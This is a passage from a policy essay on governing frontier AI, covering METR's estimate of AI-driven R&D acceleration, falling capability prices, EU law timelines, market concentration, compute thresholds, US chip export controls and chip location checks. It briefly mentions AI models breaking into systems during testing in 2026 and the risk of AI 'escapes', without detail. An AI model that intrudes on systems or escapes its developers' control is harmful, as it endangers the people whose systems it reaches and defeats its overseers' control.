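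METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

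Outsiders cannot check that attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers a rival explanation based on public scores. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic may have gone through the same change a year later. If so, the speed-up would be a one-time increase.

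Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, accepts METR's attribution and estimates how much help from AI it implies. Progress depends on better methods as well as on more compute, so doubling the overall pace means finding better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. That in turn takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

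rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, researchers need about 6 (2.5²) times as much labour to find methods 2.5 times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, guesses that the figure is around 10. Anthropic employees informally reported about 12.

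Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow it. Even if progress accelerates no further, a legislative timetable based on the pace of 2024 could be too slow by a factor of two.

### The falling price of a given ability

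Task horizons follow the best models, but someone with a ten-year-old laptop can do harm without the best model if last year's best has become cheap. The research group Epoch AI found that the price per token (a short piece of text) for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Work that cost $1,000 at the start of that period would cost less than $100 at the end, provided the newer model does not use more tokens to finish it.

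Prices fell faster for some tasks than for others. A cheap model can match an expensive one on a benchmark and still be worse at unfamiliar work, especially if its developer tuned it to questions like those on the benchmark. The price of the newest abilities may not fall at all. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more costly models.

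As AI gets cheaper, a rule that covers only a few large companies may stop being enough. If only three companies can offer a dangerous ability, a government can supervise those three. Once many others can offer it at a hundredth of the price, an exemption for small developers may leave unregulated the ability the law was meant to control.

### Two European laws

The European Union has passed major laws on both technologies, and they took about as long as each other.

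| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the law | December 2020 | April 2021 |
| Law enters into force | November 2022 | August 2024 |
| Main duties begin | August 2023, for the largest platforms | August 2025, for general-purpose models |
| Enforcement | December 2025, first fine | August 2026, powers over general-purpose models |
| Time from proposal to enforcement | 60 months | 64 months |

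The first fine under the Digital Services Act was €120 million, against X, formerly Twitter. The Commission objected to its paid verification badges, its incomplete archive of adverts and its refusal to give researchers data. The fine came in 2025, five years after the Commission proposed the Act. That was slow, but the rules still fit the product, because X sold adverts and ranked posts much as it had in 2020.

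The AI Act had more trouble keeping pace. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by use, with the strictest duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Although these duties were in the original proposal, they will be the last part of the law to take effect, at least 80 months after it was proposed.

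METR's trend gives a rough idea of how much AI changed in the 64 months before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If task length doubled every seven months, METR's original estimate, it would have doubled about 9 times and grown roughly 560-fold. If it doubled every four months, it would have doubled 16 times and grown about 65,000-fold. Using 4.3 months instead of 4 cuts the second figure to about 30,000-fold, so the result is very sensitive to rounding. A better estimate uses the slower rate up to the end of 2022 and the faster one afterwards, which gives almost 9,000-fold. Even that assumes the trend continued past task lengths of 16 hours, where METR's older tasks could not reliably measure it.

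These figures do not mean that AI became thousands of times more dangerous. Rewriting a large program may take a person weeks and harm nobody, while an expert might need only minutes to spot the mistake in a dangerous laboratory procedure. Harm also depends on what the model tends to do, who can use it and what safeguards are in place. METR could therefore consider Anthropic's July models low-risk despite their research abilities.

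A hospital cannot use a system that fails half the time, but an attacker who can retry might. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97 per cent of the time. In practice, retrying helps less. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

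### Does slow adoption give governments time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the pace of AI's economic and social impact depends on how fast people and organisations change the way they work, rather than on how fast capability improves. They distinguish this step from inventing a method and building useful products with it, and say it usually takes decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Hospitals, courts and banks have further reasons to be slow, because mistakes can do serious harm and existing rules require care. On this view, governments have time to adapt and should concentrate on making society resilient to whatever harm appears.

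The theory also helps explain why social media spread so fast, since nobody had to reorganise a workplace to join Facebook. Consumer chatbots are similar, so Facebook's history is a fair guide to how quickly they can reach teenagers, but electricity may be a better guide to AI in hospitals.

The evidence from 2026 supports part of the argument. The 9 to 12 minutes in Naam's comparison suggest that models are still unreliable at messy work, even in companies full of AI specialists. Kapoor told reporters that the weak results on METR's open-ended tasks were no surprise. But if METR is right about Anthropic, the kind of organisation that determines how fast capability grows has already changed how it works within about a year. METR also saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the following year.

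Slow adoption offers the least protection against attacks and escapes. The break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on hospitals or banks adopting the models, and a single group using a model to attack a power grid would not have to wait for other organisations to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defending the grid, which is sensible, but defenders then have to improve as fast as the models do. Slow adoption gives governments more time to deal with AI's effects on jobs and schools than with its use as a weapon.

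### The case against hurried lawmaking

A different objection is that old law can handle new technology. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes a cycle in which people admire an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, first called printing a "divine art" and later tried to restrict it. Dickinson argues that the general law of injury, contract, fraud and crime already covers most of what people fear, and that judges can adapt it case by case. Legislators have to guess where a technology is going, and large companies have the strongest reasons to influence the result. Agencies may then fail to update their rules because the procedure for changing them is so burdensome, which lawyers call ossification. Dickinson accepts some new law but wants changes to be rare, modest and general.

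Dickinson's examples include Mississippi's age-verification law for social media. Bluesky, a small rival to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small rival, said it lacked the means to comply. The example shows how a law can hurt small competitors, but it is weak evidence against acting early, because Mississippi passed the law in 2024, after two decades of experience with social media.

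Kreps adds that the public can act faster than Congress. In 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, a feature that told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. A security researcher exposed how it worked, almost 70,000 people signed a petition, and within weeks Facebook let users turn it off. No new law was needed. But the people Beacon harmed could see what it was doing, whereas a model may learn to find flaws in banking software without anyone outside its developer knowing. Kreps also accepts that a technology can be too new for existing law, as nuclear weapons were when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, though she does not put AI in that class.

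The Meta cases of 2026 are the best recent evidence for Dickinson. A New Mexico judge applied public nuisance, a doctrine much older than the internet, to recommendation software, and states obtained limits on Meta's products that Congress had never enacted. The AI Act's postponed duties also fit the complaint that detailed laws are brittle. But the results against Meta came twenty years after Facebook opened to the public, and mostly after the injuries had occurred. General law works well when victims survive, can identify who harmed them, and can be compensated for at least part of the loss. It can also deter harm, but less so when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns.

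### Rules that age well

Fast change is a stronger argument against detailed rules than against early ones, because a rule lasts longer if it does not depend on the features or abilities that exist when legislators write it.

Process rules keep up with new technology by making companies look for dangers. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. This duty covers short videos and would cover a feature nobody has invented yet, whereas a ban on endless scrolling would cover only that feature. A company can still complete the assessment and change nothing, so the regulator needs the power to demand changes.

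Some rules need a number, because a company must know whether a duty applies to it. Legislators can write the purpose into law and delegate the number to an agency, as the AI Act does by letting the Commission adjust its compute threshold. The agency must then update the number, which ossification can delay, and must be able to measure what the number refers to. If a 2025 law had imposed duties on models with a time horizon above 20 hours, METR's tasks could not have reliably shown by May 2026 which models qualified. Letting an agency switch to a different measure is safer than naming one test in a statute.

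A threshold can also take effect before anyone has measured the danger. Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for AI research progressing twice as fast, which is met when the company either observes that pace or expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A legal duty could also depend on forecasts, but a developer that makes its own forecasts could avoid the duty by predicting no such acceleration.

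A review date, like an expiry date, makes legislators return to a rule, and the interval between reviews should match how fast the technology changes. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.3 months, it grows about sevenfold between annual reviews and about 2,300-fold between reviews four years apart. Many legislatures could not fully revise a law every year, but an agency could adjust a threshold that often while legislators reconsider the whole law less frequently. Serious incidents should also trigger a review, because another incident like the Hugging Face intrusion would probably come before the next scheduled one.

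## Why a few companies dominate each market

Sanders and Schneier listed monopolisation among the attributes that AI shares with social media. A few companies lead both markets, but for different reasons. People find it hard to leave a social network because other people are on it. In frontier AI, the barrier to competitors is the cost of developing a model, which runs to billions of dollars however many people use it.

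### How a network effect tips a market

The simplest formula for a network effect is

value to a user = a + bn

where n is the number of other users, a is what the product would be worth with nobody else on it, and b is what each additional user adds. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, used a more general version in which each new user adds less than the one before.

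Suppose an established network has 100 million users. The product is worth 10 to each user by itself (a = 10), and every million users add 0.1, so each user gets 10 + (0.1 × 100) = 20. A rival then launches a better product, worth 15 by itself. If everyone moved there, each person would get 15 + 10 = 25. But the first person to move would get only 15, so nobody wants to go first. The rival becomes the better choice only after it has attracted more than 25 million users. Beyond that point, each departure makes the old network even less attractive, and the market shifts to the rival.

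Buyers' expectations alone can therefore decide which company dominates. In Katz and Shapiro's model, companies sell equally good products, and buyers must choose before they know how large each network will be. If buyers expect one company to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. If we add a difference in quality to the model, as in the example, the better product can lose.

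People are less locked in to a social network when they can use two at once. Facebook users could open a TikTok account without closing their Facebook one, so trying TikTok took some time but didn't cut them off from their friends.

### TikTok and the case against Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued Facebook in 2020. It argued that the company had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had protected it by buying Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had approved both purchases.

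In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). TikTok, which is central to the ruling, reached the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025. Boasberg concluded that TikTok and YouTube competed directly with Facebook and Instagram, which left Meta with about 30 per cent of the time people spent on such apps. The FTC's expert put Meta's share at 54 per cent with YouTube excluded, but Boasberg considered even that too low to show a monopoly, especially as the share seemed to be falling.

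TikTok had found a way around the network effect. It recommended strangers' videos based on what each person had watched, so a new user with no friends on the app still got an entertaining feed. In the formula, TikTok had a high a, and the rest of its value depended much less on friends. It still needed people to make videos, but they could post the same ones on several apps. Meta copied the format, and by January 2025 Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at friends' content. Facebook's friend network had also become less valuable as it aged, because many long-standing users had lists full of people they no longer knew.

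The ruling is good evidence that network effects did not keep rivals out permanently, but much weaker evidence that such markets correct themselves quickly. TikTok arrived seven years after the monopoly began, by the FTC's account, and its format depended on smartphones, cheap mobile data and better recommendation software. Boasberg also decided only whether Meta had a monopoly in 2025, because the statute the FTC used allows injunctions only against present or imminent violations. The FTC could therefore have lost even if Meta had been a monopolist in 2014.

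That part of the history supports early action, whatever caused the concentration. Reviewing a merger before it happens is easier than undoing it eleven years later, when the market has changed and the two companies have combined their operations. The same reasoning would apply if a leading AI developer tried to buy a promising rival.

The case also depended on how the judge defined the market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, warns that concentration alone does not prove market power, and that the verdict can change with the market's definition. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, puts the share of Anthropic's Claude in business use of AI for coding at 54 per cent, which happens to equal Meta's share when YouTube is excluded from its market. Anthropic's share would be smaller in a market that included every AI model and every use.

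### The cost of staying at the frontier

The research and training behind a model cost the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Economists call this a fixed cost. Companies must cover it from their margin, which here means revenue minus the cost of serving customers. If N companies share the industry's yearly margin M equally, and each must spend F a year to stay at the frontier, they can all survive only if M/N is at least F. So

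N ≤ M / F

If the margin is $60 billion and the fixed cost is $15 billion per company, at most four companies can survive. If five companies split the margin equally, each would get $12 billion and lose money. If the fixed cost doubles to $30 billion, only two can survive. Unequal shares also reduce the number. With the original cost of $15 billion, a leader that took half the margin would leave $30 billion, enough for only two others.

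Katz and Shapiro noted that network effects resemble fixed costs because both can limit the number of active companies. In their model, however, any number of networks can coexist if buyers expect them to, whereas the limit set by fixed costs doesn't depend on expectations. Investors can keep additional AI companies in business only as long as they are willing to cover the losses.

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the one for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training of the models it released. Much of the rest went to experiments and to producing artificial training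 data.

Spending has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and then nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

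Much of this spending goes to answering customers' requests, which is not a fixed cost. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If it does so again in 2026, research will cost about $25 billion, so the $15 billion in the example is a realistic order of magnitude. Long contracts also make more of the spending fixed. Anthropic has signed $630 billion of them, and Tully (2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) calculates that it must pay 70 per cent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Other readings of the same share prospectus range from $567 billion (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) to roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

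Rising costs do not necessarily reduce the number of companies a market can support, because margins can rise too. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. For each dollar spent on compute, it earned about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then roughly $1.70 in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion. If revenue falls behind what developers have contracted to spend on compute, some may have to merge or stop building frontier models.

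### Natural monopoly at the top, competition below

The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek similarly argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected intense competition among less capable models. Their 2025 article *Concentrating Intelligence* describes fierce rivalry among the leading developers but warns that the market could still tip towards dominance by one or a few companies. It also warns about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, such as data centres, models and the apps that use them.

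Epoch AI's figures help explain why competition can continue behind the frontier. If most of the money is spent finding out what works, a company that learns this later can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The fixed cost therefore limits the number of leading companies much more than the number that can offer last year's capabilities.

No single company had come to dominate the AI market by late 2026. OpenAI had by far the best-known chatbot, but Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, and Fortune (2026) judged that Anthropic seemed to have moved ahead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that the lead might not last, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. Anthropic's quarterly growth then slowed from about 150 per cent to 45 per cent. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers' dislike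 of several new Claude models and to a strong new model from OpenAI.

Anthropic, founded in 2021, could get this far because investors can pay a company's fixed costs. It raised $65 billion in May 2026 alone. But investors could not have bought a new social network the friendships that people already had on Facebook.

### How many companies there are to regulate

The number of companies a regulator must deal with depends on what the law covers. Epoch AI tracks the compute of five leading frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Epoch AI found 33 publicly known models that had probably passed it by about mid-2025, and another 22 that might have. For social media, the European Commission lists the services it has designated as very large under the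 Digital Services Act, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Group | Number | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| Leading frontier developers | 5 | September 2026 |
| Known models above the EU threshold | 33 | about mid-2025 |
| Developers of those models | 12 | about mid-2025 |
| Very large platforms and search engines | 28 | November 2026 |

The 28 services include online shops, pornography sites and Wikipedia. Only about nine are social media in the ordinary sense, and eight companies own them. The social media and AI lists also overlap. Google, Meta and the owner of SpaceXAI all run large social platforms, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

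The number of models above the threshold will grow as compute becomes cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Many of them will be far behind the frontier, and Epoch AI points out that regulators will therefore have to either raise the threshold or supervise many models. The number of companies may not grow much, since only 12 companies made the 33 models on the list.

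A government can act quickly because there are so few frontier developers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. This speed and informality make it hard for the public to know why officials acted or relented.

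An investigation can take two years or more even when a regulator has few companies to supervise. The European Commission fined the online shop Temu 19 months after opening proceedings, X after about two years, and AliExpress after 28 months. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and had not fined it under the Digital Services Act by November 2026. These companies have the money to contest every finding, and each case involves complicated products that change during the investigation.

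A small industry can also have more direct access to politicians. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Supervising five developers does not cover the thousands of businesses that build on their models, or anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

### How AI users could get stuck

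Frontier AI began without a strong network effect, but it could acquire something similar, for example through assistants' memory of their users. Suppose each month of stored history makes an assistant worth 0.5 units of value more to its user, and a rival is worth 5 units more to someone starting afresh. Anyone who has used the old assistant for more than ten months will stay with it. A new user will choose the rival, because other people's stored history doesn't make the old assistant more useful to them. Memory therefore helps a company keep its existing customers but not attract new ones, whereas Facebook's network did both. Memory will matter more once most people have chosen an assistant.

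The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish two ways a product can learn from customer data. With within-user learning, the product learns from one customer and improves for that customer. With across-user learning, a company uses data from all its customers to improve the product for everyone. This works more like a network effect, since a larger company can offer newcomers a better product. The size of this advantage depends on the learning curve. The leader can stay ahead if the product keeps improving with more data, but if improvement levels off after a million users, a rival needs only that many to catch up.

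*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a model in which this feedback can push AI towards monopoly. The leader's advantage keeps growing if the ratio between how strongly user data improves an AI model and how quickly that data loses its value is above a critical level. The paper argues that early AI models learnt mainly from public text, which favoured competition, and that the industry is moving past the critical level as training relies more on human feedback and artificial data.

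Anthropic's rise suggests that this has not already happened. ChatGPT had far more users and so should have had better data, but it did not stay ahead in revenue. One explanation is that developers can often replace user data by paying experts or generating tasks whose answers software can check. But the record is still short, and data from AI agents doing real work may be harder to replace than data from casual conversations.

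Other companies' software can add to lock-in. Katz and Shapiro gave the example of personal computers, where a popular machine attracted more programs, which made it more popular still. PitchBook expects something similar in business, arguing that a company that has built Claude into its software testing and legal compliance will not remove it just because another model scores better. It estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value within 6 to 12 months, but that switching costs last longer. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter does not contradict this, because existing customers may have stayed while new ones went elsewhere. Switching is much easier for a customer who only sends text to a model and receives text back, since the customer's program often needs only small changes to use another developer's model.

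Companies that own existing platforms could also use them to favour their own AI. People reach AI through search engines, browsers, app stores and voice assistants, and Ramzanali and Lenhart criticise Congress for never regulating the large companies that run them. A phone maker that installs its own assistant can win users who never compare it with another. The network effects of older products could therefore help determine which companies win in AI. Control of these channels has not decided the contest so far, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic started with a phone, a browser or a social network.

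Open-weight models make it harder to lock customers in, since a customer unhappy with one supplier can get the same model from another. PitchBook accepts that these models are narrowing the gap on benchmarks but thinks businesses will still pay for integration and support. Open-weight competition would give customers more choice among ordinary models but perhaps less among the best. If it forces leading developers to cut prices and the industry's total margin falls from $60 billion to $30 billion, the market has room for two leading developers with fixed costs of $15 billion each, instead of four.

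### What would let more rivals in

Interoperability rules require competing services to work together, so that a user of one network can message people on another. Under such a rule, everyone in the earlier example could reach all 100 million people from either network. The old network would still be worth 20, but the new one would be worth 15 + 10 = 25 even to its first user. People would choose the better product, and the new network would not need to reach a critical mass of users.

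Katz and Shapiro explain why companies may not make their networks compatible voluntarily. A company with a large network tends to oppose compatibility, even when users would gain more than the company would lose, because it would give up its advantage. If the companies must agree on a common standard, the largest can refuse. A smaller rival may be able to build an adapter that connects to the larger network without permission, but the larger company can try to stop it in court. These are reasons for a government to require interoperability.

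Vanberg (2005), in *Network Externalities and Interconnection Incentives*, argues against compulsory rules in markets that rivals can enter, because companies will balance compatibility and variety better than governments will. TikTok gives this argument some support, because it succeeded without a law forcing Facebook to connect with it. But it succeeded by offering a different kind of product, which did little for people who wanted a better version of Facebook. Partial compatibility can also do harm. Katz and Shapiro show that linking only some networks can reduce the total number of users, and the companies left out may lose customers.

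Data portability, which lets people take their data to another service, reduces the work of switching but does less to weaken the network effect, because people can move their photographs without moving their friends. A portable contact list helps more, because it makes it easier for groups to find each other again. TikTok, for example, encourages new users to import their phone contacts and their Facebook and Instagram friends.

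Portability suits AI assistants better than social networks, because a user's stored history is useful even if no one else switches. A law could require developers to export it in a format that other assistants can read. Katz and Shapiro's result suggests doing this early, before one company has so much to lose that it fights the rule. The export would need safeguards, because a file containing years of private conversations would be valuable to a thief. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* supports requiring companies to share training data with each other. This would weaken the advantage a company gets from learning across users, but create greater privacy risks.

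None of these rules reduces the fixed cost of training. Even if every customer could switch assistants instantly, a total margin of $60 billion would support only four companies that each needed $15 billion. Easier switching could reduce the number of companies, because stronger price competition would shrink the margin. Splitting a frontier developer in two would create two companies that must each pay the full cost of training.

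To make room for more companies, a government would have to reduce what each one pays, for example by giving researchers and new developers access to publicly funded compute. At current spending, matching even one leading developer would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, so public money is more likely to support good models behind the frontier. A government could instead accept that there will be few leaders and regulate them more closely. Vipra and Korinek recommend standards for safety, privacy and reliability because competition will not do enough to enforce quality. They also want competition authorities to stop a dominant developer from taking over the businesses that depend on its models. A government could do that by separating a developer from its app store or search engine, without anyone having to pay for the same training twice.

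## Chips as a point of control

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. At several stages of production, so few suppliers can do the work that whoever controls them controls the later stages. Governments already use these chokepoints to decide which countries can buy the best chips, and some researchers want to use them to supervise AI development as well. Social media companies also depended on a few suppliers, but at a different stage.

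### From lithography to the data centre

| Stage | What happens | Largest suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light | ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced type |
| Fabrication | Factories make chips that other companies have designed | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks of memory chips feed data to the processor | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% |
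| Chip design | Engineers design processors for AI | Nvidia, about 60% |
| Cloud data centres | Companies run the chips and rent out their use | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% |

The finest circuit patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML spent decades and billions of dollars developing machines that use it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a rival could not appear quickly.

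TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make chips for other companies. Its share of that business reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives the figures for its two nearest rivals. All three shares include cheap chips for cars and household appliances, so they probably understate TSMC's lead in AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips.

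Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory in large amounts. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives their revenue shares for the same quarter, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

In 2023, Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Google and Amazon now design many of their own AI chips, and Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided about 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

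### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that make it a good target for regulation:

- It is detectable. A large data centre can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts of power, and only about 140 of that size existed in 2023.
- It is excludable. The owner of a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip that is busy with one person's program cannot run another's at the same time.
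- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory.
- Few suppliers make it, so a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies.

The other ingredients of AI lack most of these properties. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Counting the members of a research team doesn't measure its talent.

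Detection also has limits, because a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are doing. To find out, regulators need reports from the operator, which may expose customers' private data and trade secrets.

Sastry and colleagues discuss a range of policies beyond export bans. Governments could learn more about AI development by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could influence who develops AI by giving computing time to projects with public benefits. They could also enforce rules through the hardware, for example with chips that cannot start a very large training run until several parties approve it. The 19 co-authors disagree about which of these policies are desirable, and some would need years of research before they worked.

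Sastry and colleagues want to regulate development because they think regulating use would miss some of the worst dangers. Running one copy of a model takes little hardware, so regulators could not find every copy. A model can also do harm inside its developer's own systems before release, as happened in the break-ins during testing in 2026.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. A developer can estimate in advance whether a model will cross it:

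training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, which comes to two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

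This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the threshold of 10^26 in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act would require the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks, but the model would not count as a frontier model under California's law.

Training on this scale is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that capacity, training the model would take 16,000 of these chips 65 days.

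A compute threshold lets developers know before training whether the law applies to them, and lets university laboratories know that they are exempt. Because the threshold does not measure danger, regulators can then test the models above it to find out which are dangerous.

### Four years of export controls

The United States has used its power over chips mainly to limit what China can buy. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and sold it in China without a licence.

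BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, so the H800 needed a licence too. It also acted against purchases through other countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, sellers now needed a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

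The next rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and restricted exports of some model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide for exporters, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this left companies unsure which earlier requirements still applied. In September 2025 BIS tightened its rules on the affiliates of restricted companies, then suspended the change for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). On 31 May 2026 BIS had to remind exporters that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad remained in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

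Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres. A rule in effect since 19 November 2026 requires sellers to get a licence before supplying chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Those chips would take almost four years to train the 400-billion-parameter model, so the rule covers customers much smaller than a frontier developer.

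The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies there. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

Congress is preparing to write some of these restrictions into law. On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

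- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after allowing 150 days for allied governments to align their own controls.

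The administration currently considers case by case whether to allow sales to China of the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell. The bills would make it harder for a president to relax the rules for the newest chips.

### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Location checks can use the speed of light. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply that only that chip could have produced. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled no more than 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is still in an approved region, if its owner has not extracted the secret key it uses to reply, but it cannot show who is using the chip.

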